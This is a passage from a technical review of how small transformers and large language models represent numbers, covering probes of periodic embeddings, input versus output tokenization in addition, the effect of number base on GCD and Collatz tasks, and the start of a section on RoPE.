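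All four spectra had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes recovered the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with a kappa of 0.85 and from Gated DeltaNet's with 0.78. Probes on the LSTM's embeddings and on the raw frequencies performed at chance for every divisor.

The raw frequencies have spikes because people prefer round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted numbers in the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, compared with 881 times for 99 and 429 times for 101. An excess at every tenth number alone can produce peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2, because a sharp pulse that repeats every ten steps has equal power at every multiple of 1/10. Embeddings that reflect little more than how common each number is will show the same peaks.

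The LSTM seems to be such a network. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw frequencies, and its $\Phi_{10}$ was larger than the transformer's. But along the direction that best separates the classes, its ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller. The variance within each class was also extremely uneven, 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, and it obscured the periodic signal.

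An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Letting each layer add to its input, as a transformer's layers do, raised kappa from chance to 0.39 for the last digit and 0.85 for parity. So even with the same data and tokenizer, changing how layers pass on information can determine whether a standard probe finds anything in the embeddings.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and its optimizer, Muon, but changed what the model could learn from the text. The Swap Numbers condition left the words in place but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the data. Unigram Replace drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. The Isolate conditions limited how many numbers the model could see at once, and the context-length conditions cut the text into short windows.

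| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, windows of 1,024 tokens | 0.85 |
| Isolate-8 (at most eight numbers together) | 0.77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 0.72 |
| Isolate-2 | 0.53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 0.52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 0.47 |
| Isolate-1 | 0.45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| Swap Numbers | 0.29 |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

The spikes hardly changed in any condition, including Unigram Replace, which preserves nothing about numbers except how common they are. The separable classes depended on the text around each number. Under Isolate-1, where two numbers never appeared together, the model still got about halfway to the full score from the surrounding words alone. Having other numbers in the context accounted for much of the remaining gap.

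The optimizer also mattered, and its effect differed between architectures. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised kappa for the last digit from 0.72 to 0.85 in the transformer and from 0.70 to 0.78 in Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.77 in Mamba-2, another recurrent network. The spectra were again nearly identical, so looking at them alone would not have revealed any of these differences.

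Probe scores can also understate how much information is present. In the unaltered transformer, the probe for the remainder on division by 5 had a kappa of 0.64 and an accuracy of 71 percent. Both were lower than for the last digit, where accuracy was 87 percent, even though the last digit determines that remainder. The probe for division by 5 has to put numbers ending in 1 and numbers ending in 6 into the same class, and flat boundaries may be unable to do that if the two groups lie far apart.

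Such failures are less common in large models. In eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, kappa for the last digit was at least 0.99. Remainders on division by 3, which the small transformers never learned, had a kappa of 0.34 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.998 in Llama-3-8B. For division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.84. The small networks therefore show that spikes can occur without separable classes, but they aren't evidence of what current models lack.

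Other regular shapes also come from the text. The embeddings of the twelve months lie on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this circle from how often months occur near one another. They find that this frequency depends mainly on the gap between two months, so January and March are related in much the same way as June and August. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in any such table are waves, and simple word-embedding models learn those patterns.

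The prediction matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models. The circle remained after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the time of year and carry the same information. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and explains the circle of fifths in learned embeddings of musical chords.

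A circle or a wave in a model's embeddings can thus come from how people write. The model may well learn to use such a pattern, but the pattern would be there even if the model didn't use it, so its presence is weak evidence about what the model computes.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A model may not use even well-separated classes to produce its answers. Fu and colleagues found indirect evidence that the classes help. They fine-tuned two of their transformers on six- and nine-digit addition, and the one trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one trained on Unigram Replace text. However, random numbers had replaced the originals in the second model's training text, so that model also missed everything else that text teaches about numbers. The geometry of the embeddings may therefore not be the reason for the difference.

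Linear probes can identify the larger of two numbers from a model's vectors much more accurately than the model can answer the same question. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs in which one number was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes on the vector at the end of the question identified the larger number 93 to 99 percent of the time. The models answered correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time, and two of them almost always named the second number, whatever its value. The comparison favored the probes, which were trained on the task, while the models were given one worked example. After fine-tuning, the models averaged 92 percent. Before fine-tuning, however, probes could recover the correct comparison even from the two models whose answers hardly depended on it.

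A probe can also predict a quantity well from a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from Llama-2-7B's internal vectors. For each probe, they copied the component along its direction from one person's vector to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but editing along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted worse, yet editing along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically for such edits cut it to 6.4.

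The explanation is a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction $v$ in the data:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_v$ is the direction's covariance with the birth year, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction along which the vectors barely vary gets a very large weight even if its link to the birth year is slight or accidental. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same people, so part of the least-squares probe's apparent accuracy is overfitting. But they found the same failure in a toy transformer for which they could list every possible input, so sampling noise can't explain it there.

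*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. Removing the 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their influence on the output changed the model's answer on 13 percent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6 percent, and removing 16 random features changed it on 1 percent. The first set was chosen partly for its influence, so the 6 percent result is the better evidence, and it shows that most of what this probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

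A model can also use information that probes have trouble recovering. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* reports that in vision models that count objects, middle-layer vectors influenced the answer even though probes recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from vectors that no longer affected the output.

Some interventions support the view that waves matter for numbers in language models. Zhou and colleagues filtered out particular frequencies in GPT-2-XL, and this damaged the part of its answers that they had predicted. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe out of sine waves. For each possible answer, they used the probe to construct a vector that it would decode as that answer. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they blended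 the vector for the right answer into one of the model's upper layers. In the best settings, this corrected 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors.

The later layers can evidently turn a wave-shaped representation of an answer into the right token. But Štefánik and colleagues supplied the answer themselves, so the result doesn't show how a model computes one. A test of the embeddings would have to change an input instead. For example, a researcher could take 347 + 231, change only the part of the first number's embedding that encodes its last digit, from 7 to 8, and check whether the model outputs 579.

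## Does the tokenizer act through what the model reads or what it must write?

A tokenizer normally splits the question and the answer by the same rule, so when a model with three-digit tokens behaves differently from one with single-digit tokens, the difference could come from either the question or the answer. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the answer matters more, because how it is split into tokens (output tokenization) determines how much the model has to work out in one step, and therefore what training rewards.

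### One choice among a thousand, or three among ten

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For the answer 578, a model that writes whole numbers has the loss

$$-\log p(578)$$

and a model that writes digits has the loss

$$-\log p(5) - \log p(7 \mid 5) - \log p(8 \mid 5, 7)$$

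where $p(7 \mid 5)$ is the probability of a 7 once the 5 is in place. During training, the program supplies the correct earlier digits, whatever the model predicted.

A random guess at a three-digit number is right one time in 1,000, whether the model writes the number as one token or as three digits. The total loss can also be the same. Suppose the correct answer is 578 and a model gives 578 and 568 a probability of one half each. With whole-number tokens, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With digits, the loss is 0 for the 5, 0.69 for the 7 and 0 for the 8. The digit losses show that the error is in the tens place, while the whole-number loss would be the same if the model had confused 578 with 123.

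Writing digits has other advantages. The network runs three times instead of once, and each of the ten digit tokens appears far more often in training than each of the thousand number tokens. An experiment that varies only the output tokenization cannot separate these advantages from the more precise feedback.

### Splitting the question and the answer separately

Released models use the same tokenizer for what they read and what they write, so Baeumel and colleagues trained their own small transformers, with four layers and 3.4 million parameters, to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. The vocabulary had a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the question and the answer could each be split into digits or kept as whole numbers, independently of the other. They trained each of the four combinations with ten random seeds for each of 18 optimizer settings, 720 networks in all. Only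 the tokens after the "=" sign counted toward the loss.

They also wrote every number backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. In the usual order, the first digit of an answer can depend on carries from every column to its right. In reverse order, each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and any carry from the column before. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) proposed reversing the answer for this reason and reported a large improvement in accuracy. Reversal makes no difference to a network that reads and writes each number as a single token, because it only relabels tokens whose embeddings start out random.

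The table gives the share of 500 held-out sums that the networks got right, averaged over the five best networks for each combination.

| Question | Answer | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

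In these results, the question's format affects accuracy about as much as the answer's format. Switching the answer from digits to a whole number lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when the question uses digits and by 13.3 points when it uses whole numbers. Switching the question from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with digit answers and by 13.6 points with whole-number answers. The loss is large only when both sides use whole numbers. But the table covers only the best networks, so it gives little information about how reliably each kind learns.

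The learning curves, which cover all ten seeds, are better evidence for the argument. Networks that read and wrote digits learned quickly and reached the ceiling with every seed, while networks that read and wrote whole numbers often failed to reach it. When the input and output formats differed, the curves resembled those of networks that used the output format for both.

The all-whole-number networks got the units digit right in 85.7 percent of sums and the whole answer right in 85.3 percent, so nearly all their wrong answers had the wrong units digit. This would fit a network that estimates the size of the sum but has trouble with the exact remainder, like the one-token networks trained from random weights that were often off by one.

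### What probes find at the "=" sign

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes at "=", where the network has read the whole question but written nothing. In the networks that write digits, the probes recovered only the units digit, which comes first in reverse order. Their accuracy on the tens digit stayed near the 10 percent expected from guessing. In the networks that write whole numbers, the probes recovered all three digits by the last layer, however the question was tokenized. They were weaker on the units digit in the networks that both read and write whole numbers.

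The probes' success with whole-number answers is expected, because the last vector at "=" has to pick out one token among a thousand. Their failure with digit answers is more informative, because the question already contains everything needed to work out the tens digit, yet the network has not represented that digit in a form the probes can find. However, the probes look only for digits of the answer, not for intermediate quantities such as carries. The experiment also did not edit the vectors, so it does not establish that the computation is readable.

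Baeumel and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the minimal computation hypothesis, which is that a model computes what the next token requires and that training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more.

The word "direct" matters because attention can draw on the vector at "=" when the network writes the tens digit, so the loss on that digit can also change what the network computes at "=", one step earlier. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such preparation pre-caching and contrast it with "breadcrumbs", information computed for the current token that happens to be useful later.

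To distinguish preparation from breadcrumbs, they trained transformers while blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later tokens back to earlier positions. Transformers learned an artificial task designed to require preparation under ordinary training, but not with blocking. On ordinary text, blocking raised the loss of a small GPT-2 model only from 3.28 to 3.40, which suggests that the model relied mostly on breadcrumbs. Blocking raised the loss more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

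In reversed addition, a network gains little by computing later tokens in advance, because at the next position it can access the same question and use all four layers again. The probe results therefore support the hypothesis in a case where the network doesn't need to compute ahead.

Because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, training can also produce features that the next token doesn't need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that didn't affect the next legal move, though less well than the state of squares that did. They traced the training signal and found that the loss on the next move made no detectable contribution to the representation of the irrelevant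 squares, which came from pre-caching and the shared weights.

Learning one digit can also depend on the loss on another. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers and write the answer in reverse. The networks still learned the highest digit first, though they wrote it last, and they learned faster with the usual order. When the researchers removed the thousands digit from the loss, the networks never learned the other three digits and got them wrong about 90 percent of the time, as if guessing. Reversal makes it possible to compute each digit from its own column, but networks do not necessarily learn to do so.

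### When the first digit depends on the last

The usual digit order, with the most significant digit first, is a harder test for the minimal computation hypothesis. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units carry into the tens, and the tens then carry into the hundreds. A model that writes the 4 first therefore has to account for the tens and units, although the loss on that token measures only how well it predicts the 4.

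Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order. They probed networks that wrote digits and got every test sum right. The table compares the accuracy of linear probes at "=" in the last layer.

| Question | Digit of the answer | Reverse order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Digits | Third | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | Second | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Whole numbers | Third | 0.18 | 0.56 |

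They interpret the increase as "breadcrumbs", or by-products of computing the current token. The network needs the carry to get the first digit right, and working out the carry makes the later digits partly readable. This interpretation keeps the hypothesis consistent with the result by broadening "what the next token requires" to include everything the token depends on. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that performance may be brittle on tasks where the loss never directly measures such by-products.

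The carry alone can't account for all of the increase. If the digits are random, a probe given only whether the tens column produced a carry could predict the tens digit correctly about 19 percent of the time. Probes reach 29 percent on the networks that read digits and 69 percent on those that read whole numbers. Both kinds of network write digits, so the difference in what probes find at "=" must come from the input. Perhaps the networks that read whole numbers compute something closer to the full sum before they write anything.

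Some released models show a similar pattern. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) probed three models just before they wrote the first token of a three-digit sum. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes recovered the first digit well, the second less well and the third less than 24 percent of the time. In Llama-3-8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, the probes recovered all three digits.

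*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one column ahead when they add. For 147 + 293, this is enough, because 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units digits are. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units and the model has to guess. The paper predicts an accuracy of 97.4 percent on the first digit, close to Gemma's 97.1 and Mistral's 94.6. This calculation assumes that all 19 possible column sums are equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the prediction for random digits should be 95 percent. Better evidence comes from sets of sums that isolate each kind of carry. On these, Mistral and Gemma made most of their errors on the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9.

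### Digits at "=" without order in the embeddings

Baeumel and colleagues found that probes can recover all three digits of the answer in networks that use one token per number, even though Fu and colleagues found no stable periodic pattern in the embeddings of such networks. The two results are compatible because Baeumel and colleagues probed the residual stream at "=", after the layers had processed the question, rather than the embeddings. A network can start with a thousand embeddings in no obvious order and still produce a vector from which a probe can recover the answer's digits.

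The studies also agree that networks using one token per number learned to add with some seeds and not with others. Baeumel and colleagues also tried a probe that places each digit on a circle. It failed on the networks that read and wrote whole numbers, so the digits at "=" were not arranged on circles there either. It worked on networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers, which suggests that the input affects how a network represents its answer.

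Both studies attribute their results to what each output token requires. But Fu and colleagues changed the input and the output together, so their experiments alone can't establish that the output causes periodic embeddings.

### From small networks to large models

How hard it is to write a number as a single token may depend on the model's size. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on strings generated by an artificial grammar that uses three different characters. Grouping the input characters in threes helped models of every size. Grouping the output characters in threes hurt models with 2.4 million parameters but helped models with 85 million. The addition networks, with 3.4 million, are close to the smaller size. But size may not be enough, since one-token addition was also unreliable in Fu and colleagues' networks of 300 million parameters.

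Coarser input helped in the grammar task but hurt in the addition task. One reason might be that the grammar's three characters form only 27 groups of three, whereas the ten digits form 1,000, and a network has to learn a separate embedding for each group.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied large models and found groups of feed-forward neurons that each affect one digit position. Changing a group altered the model's answer mainly at that position. According to the later tokenization study, models that write whole numbers at once had three such groups and models that write one digit at a time had only one, as the output argument predicts. But each model splits its input and output the same way, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

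Unlike the small networks, large models also learn about numbers from ordinary text, and later training may reward a complete solution instead of each token. They can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which reduces how much each step has to do. Baeumel and colleagues say their experiment can't predict how large the effect of output tokenization is in practice.

Readers can't judge from most published comparisons how much the tokenizer matters. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and none of those considered how the split affects what the model has to write. Of the other 109, 83 compared models that write single digits with models that write longer groups of digits, 20 tested only one kind, and 6 included models whose tokenizers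 are not public. The search covered only papers with words such as "math" or "number" in the title, so the proportions may differ in other papers.

If Llama 3 and Qwen get different scores on the same sums, part of the difference may come from how much of the answer each has to produce in one token. This can also distort comparisons of how readable models are. A probe for the tens digit may succeed at "=" in Llama 3 and fail in Gemma only because Llama 3 has to include that digit in its next token.

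## How does the number base change which algorithm appears?

Grouping digits in threes has the same effect as calculating in base 1000. Researchers have tried many more bases by training small models from scratch on numbers written with one token per digit. The number 160 is 1, 6, 0 in base 10 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 in base 2. In base 30, where every value from 0 to 29 has its own symbol, it is 5, 10, because 5 × 30 + 10 = 160. The correct answers are the same in every base, but the last few digits reveal different facts about the number depending on the base.

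### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to write the GCD of two random numbers up to a million, with a separate model for each base. Accuracy on new random pairs ranged from 61.3 percent in bases 31, 211 and 997 to 96.8 percent in base 420.

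The low scores are almost no evidence that the model learned to compute GCDs, because always answering 1 would do about as well. The GCD of two random numbers is $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$, which is 61 percent for $k = 1$. A second test used equal numbers of pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. In base 10, the model got only 13 of the 100 values right, although its accuracy on random pairs was 84.7 percent.

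Three rules predict nearly every output, including the wrong ones:

- The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs that have the same GCD.
- The GCDs it gets right are 1 and products of primes that divide the base.
- For any other GCD, it answers with the largest of these values that divides the true one.

In base 10, the model correctly predicts GCDs of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and a few larger products of 2s and 5s. For pairs whose GCD is 15, such as 30 and 45, it answers 5 in base 10 and 1 in base 2.

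Trailing digits explain both answers. In base 10, the last digits of 30 and 45 show that 5 divides both numbers and that 2 does not divide 45. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so the last digit alone doesn't determine it. In base 2, the numbers are 11110 and 101101. The number of zeros at the end of a binary number is the number of times 2 divides it. Here 101101 ends in no zeros, so the largest power of two that divides both numbers is $2^0 = 1$.

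Charton writes that models learn only the divisors that can be tested from a number's last two digits. This fits the results for larger bases, such as base 210, where the model learned to test for 4 but not for 8. But in base 10 the model learned to test for 16, which requires the last four digits, so the two-digit limit doesn't hold for every base.

The rules also predict accuracy. If a model is right whenever the GCD has no prime factor outside the base $B$, its accuracy on random pairs is

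$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\prod_{p \mid B}\frac{p^2}{p^2-1}$$

where the product runs over the primes that divide $B$. For base 10 this is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24 = 0.844.

| Base | Primes in the base | GCDs right, out of 100 | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
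| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |

An appendix to the study combines the primes differently and predicts 88.6 percent for base 10 and 80.3 percent for base 15. The direct calculation fits the measurements much better, which further supports the three rules.

Larger models did no better. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3 percent with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4 percent with 714 million. The length of training and the choice of data had more effect. One model in base 1000 made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples, then its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from almost zero to 93 percent within five rounds. Including many more small numbers in the training data raised accuracy to at least 94 percent in every base, and the base-10 model then got 48 of the 100 values right.

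The training data also determine which answer a model gives for a group of pairs it can't tell apart. When Charton trained on equal numbers of pairs for each GCD, the base-10 model still treated GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9 alike, but it answered 1 for all of them in one round, 11 or 19 in the next, and 73 in the round after. Accuracy on random pairs over those rounds fell from 81 to 6 to 4 percent. With ordinary random pairs, the smallest GCD in each group is also the most common, so a model that learns the most frequent answer appears to be choosing the largest divisor it can detect.

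### Long Collatz steps

A Collatz sequence follows one rule: halve $n$ if it is even, and replace it with $(3n+1)/2$ if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained models to predict a "long step", which starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 19, the odd rule gives 29 and then 44. Halving gives 22 and then 11, so the answer is 11. With $k$ uses of the odd rule and $k'$ halvings, the long step is

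$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k\,(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 19, both counts are 2, and the formula gives (9/4 × 20 − 1)/4 = 11.

The hard part is finding the two counts, $k$ and $k'$. In base 2, $k$ is the number of 1s at the end of $n$. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last $k + k' + 1$ binary digits of $n$ determine both counts. For 19, which is 10011 in binary, these are all five digits.

One study trained a model for each of the 56 bases from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with $n$ up to a trillion. Accuracy was at least 88 percent in every even base except 38, but below 72 percent in 23 of the 28 odd bases. It reached 99.7 percent in bases 16, 24 and 32, compared with 37 percent in base 11 and 25 percent in base 3.

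Accuracy rose in sudden steps, to the same levels in every base. At each step, a model learned one or more new classes of numbers whose binary forms end in the same digits, even if it never received a number in binary. The table lists the first classes.

| New binary endings | Counts $(k, k')$ | Accuracy after learning them |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| 1101 and 00111 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% |
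| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.875% |

A trained model typically got over 95 percent of the numbers in a learned class right and less than 1 percent of the others. The models in bases 15 and 17, each about 82 percent accurate, were both right or both wrong on 98 percent of the 100,000 test numbers.

The classes appear in order of how common they are, but making the rare ones more common did not help. When the training data contained more numbers with a large $k$, no odd-base model got more than 1.3 percent of the ordinary test numbers right.

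The errors are regular too. In most odd bases, at least two thirds of the wrong answers are the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, because the model halves too few times. Given 19, a model that has learned the counts (2, 1) but not (2, 2) would answer 22 instead of 11. If $k$ is larger than any value the model has learned, it usually uses the largest $k$ it has learned and halves once. Even-base models make similar errors, but they have learned that every answer ends in an odd digit, so their answers are usually slightly off the exact multiple.

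Even bases make a number's last binary digits easier to compute. Since 24 is a multiple of 8, the last digit of a number in base 24 determines its last three binary digits. In base 3, even the last binary digit depends on every digit of the number. Charton and Narayanan tested whether models might first convert their input to binary, by training other models on base conversion alone. Almost all of these failed except when one base was a multiple of the other, and how odd-base models obtain the binary endings "remains a mystery". These failures are evidence against converting the whole number, which would take up to 40 binary digits, but weaker evidence against computing only the last four, which is all the base-11 model needed.

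Odd-base models did worse when they had to write only the two counts instead of the full long step. They always answered 1 and 1, which is right 25 percent of the time, whereas most odd-base models trained on the full step learned to distinguish several pairs of counts. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the constant answer is hard to improve on gradually because at least one of its two numbers is right 75 percent of the time.

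### Why the base matters differently in the two tasks

The base determines which rule a model learns in the GCD task, but in the Collatz task it mainly determines how fast and how far a model gets through a common sequence. This is probably because a GCD model can get correct answers using whichever primes its base makes easy to detect, whereas the two counts in the long Collatz step depend on powers of two in every base, so detecting multiples of 5 would not help. The difference between the tasks is greatest early in training, because GCD models in many bases later learn other small primes, roughly in order of size.

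A base can also make the arithmetic itself easier to learn. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained models on a single Collatz step, which halves even numbers and turns odd ones into $3n+1$. To multiply by 3 on paper, a person works from the right, tripling each digit $d$ and adding the incoming carry $c$. In base $b$, the outgoing carry is $(3d + c)/b$ rounded down. In base 6, the digit 5 produces a carry of 2 whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2. In base 8, it produces a carry of 1 if the incoming carry is 0 and 2 otherwise, so a change in the last digit can affect digits much further left.

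When a model computes $3n+1$ in a base divisible by 3, the carry out of each digit doesn't depend on the carry into it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that models would need fewer examples in these bases. To reach 90 percent accuracy, they needed about 410 different training numbers in base 6, compared with about 6,200 in base 8 and 7,300 in base 2. Replacing $3n+1$ with $5n+1$ made bases 10 and 20 easy and removed base 6's advantage. This is strong evidence that the advantage depends on how the base fits the operation, and that multiples of 3 are not easier bases in general.

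With enough data, models in all six bases became almost perfectly accurate. But all six were even, so the last digit always showed whether to halve the number or multiply it. The last digit doesn't show this in the odd bases that did worst on the long step.

### Periods in bases 10, 15 and 16

The studies of GCDs and Collatz steps examined models' answers, while Fu and colleagues examined the internal representations of networks trained to add numbers of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. Linear probes on the number embeddings perfectly recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance, and the Fourier spectrum had peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies. The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore come from decimal notation when a network learns from sums alone.

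Fu and colleagues explain base 16 in terms of coprime factors, which share no divisor except 1. Since 2 and 5 are coprime, a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last decimal digit, and a network can compute each remainder separately. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Base 16 does not split, because all its factors are powers of two. Remainders on division by 2, 4 and 8 do not determine the last base-16 digit, since 3 and 11 match on all three but have different last digits. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network gains too little from learning these remainders.

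This explains why addition in base 16 can't be simplified by splitting it into independent parts, but not why periodic structure should be missing altogether. Whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the addends are odd or even, so parity would be useful in base 16 too. Charton's model in base 1024, another power of two, learned to detect powers of two up to 64 because doing so helped it on the GCD task.

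Networks can also learn waves without coprime factors. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained to give the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number. The networks learned a small set of waves whether that number was prime, a product of different primes or a power of two such as 64. Because 59 is prime, no wave can sort the numbers by their remainder after division by a smaller factor. Each wave instead completes a whole number of cycles over 59 numbers, and several waves with different frequencies together identify the answer.

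The peaks in base 16 might be waves of this kind. A network that used them could add correctly even if every probe for division by 2, 4, 8 or 16 failed. Researchers could test this by removing the peak frequencies from the embeddings and checking whether the network still adds correctly. The coprime explanation also predicts that periods should be unstable in base 9 (3 × 3) and stable in base 14 (2 × 7). Until someone tests such cases, the explanation depends on a single base in which the periods did not appear.

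### What outputs alone can explain

Charton's two studies treat the models as black boxes and infer rules by comparing inputs with outputs. Such a rule can be a strong result because it predicts particular wrong answers on new inputs, so a few tests could refute it. It can also rule out algorithms. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a GCD, repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder when divided by the smaller one. A model that used it would answer 15 for 30 and 45 in any base, so the early GCD models weren't using it.

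But different internal procedures can produce the same outputs. Some networks trained on modular addition add by rotation, while others, called "pizzas", average the coordinates of the two points on the circle. Both can give the correct remainder for every input, so their answers alone would not distinguish them. Similarly, the trailing-digit account fits the GCD models' outputs, but it doesn't show whether a model counts zeros, stores a table of endings or combines several partial tests.

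A probe may not show which algorithm a model uses either. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that linear probes perfectly recovered a number's remainder on division by 8 from a base-8 model. They did the same from a randomly initialized network and from the raw digits, because that remainder is the number's last digit in base 8. A probe for divisibility by 5 in a base-10 GCD model could likewise succeed before any training.

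Even probes for less obvious quantities can suggest the wrong procedure. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find a chosen digit of a number $N$ in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from 0 on the right, is the remainder when $N/B^D$, rounded down, is divided by $B$. For 255 in base 16 at position 1, 255/16 is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, so the digit is 15. The models were right 99.83 percent of the time on new combinations of $N$ and $B$. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ and the quotient almost perfectly, as if the models followed the formula.

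Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding vectors from another prompt, the donor. If this connection carried the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The connection therefore carried the requested position and not the quotient. Further tests suggested that information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output mostly by separate routes. The result rules out the formula in the place where the probes made it look most likely, though not everywhere in the network.

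The regular errors in the Collatz models suggest a similar experiment. We would expect a model to answer 22 instead of 11 if it stored the number of halvings as a separate quantity and that number was one too low. Researchers could look for this quantity in the model's vectors and raise it by one. If the model uses it, the answer should change from 22 to 11.

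## How does the positional scheme change the way a model looks things up?

The positional scheme matters for every task in which a model has to find something earlier in its input, whereas the choice of tokens and number base mainly affects arithmetic. Suppose a prompt lists which object is in which box, starting with the hat, and then asks which box holds the hat. A model could find the answer by position, using the first item on the list, or by content, using the item that mentions the hat. Models that apply RoPE the same way in every layer seem to learn a different mix of these two methods from models that vary it between layers.

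### How RoPE encodes distance

Attention scores each position by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and the scored position's key vector, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the higher the score and the more weight the position gets.

RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, rotates queries and keys before attention compares them. In two dimensions, rotating a vector by an angle $\alpha$ means multiplying it by

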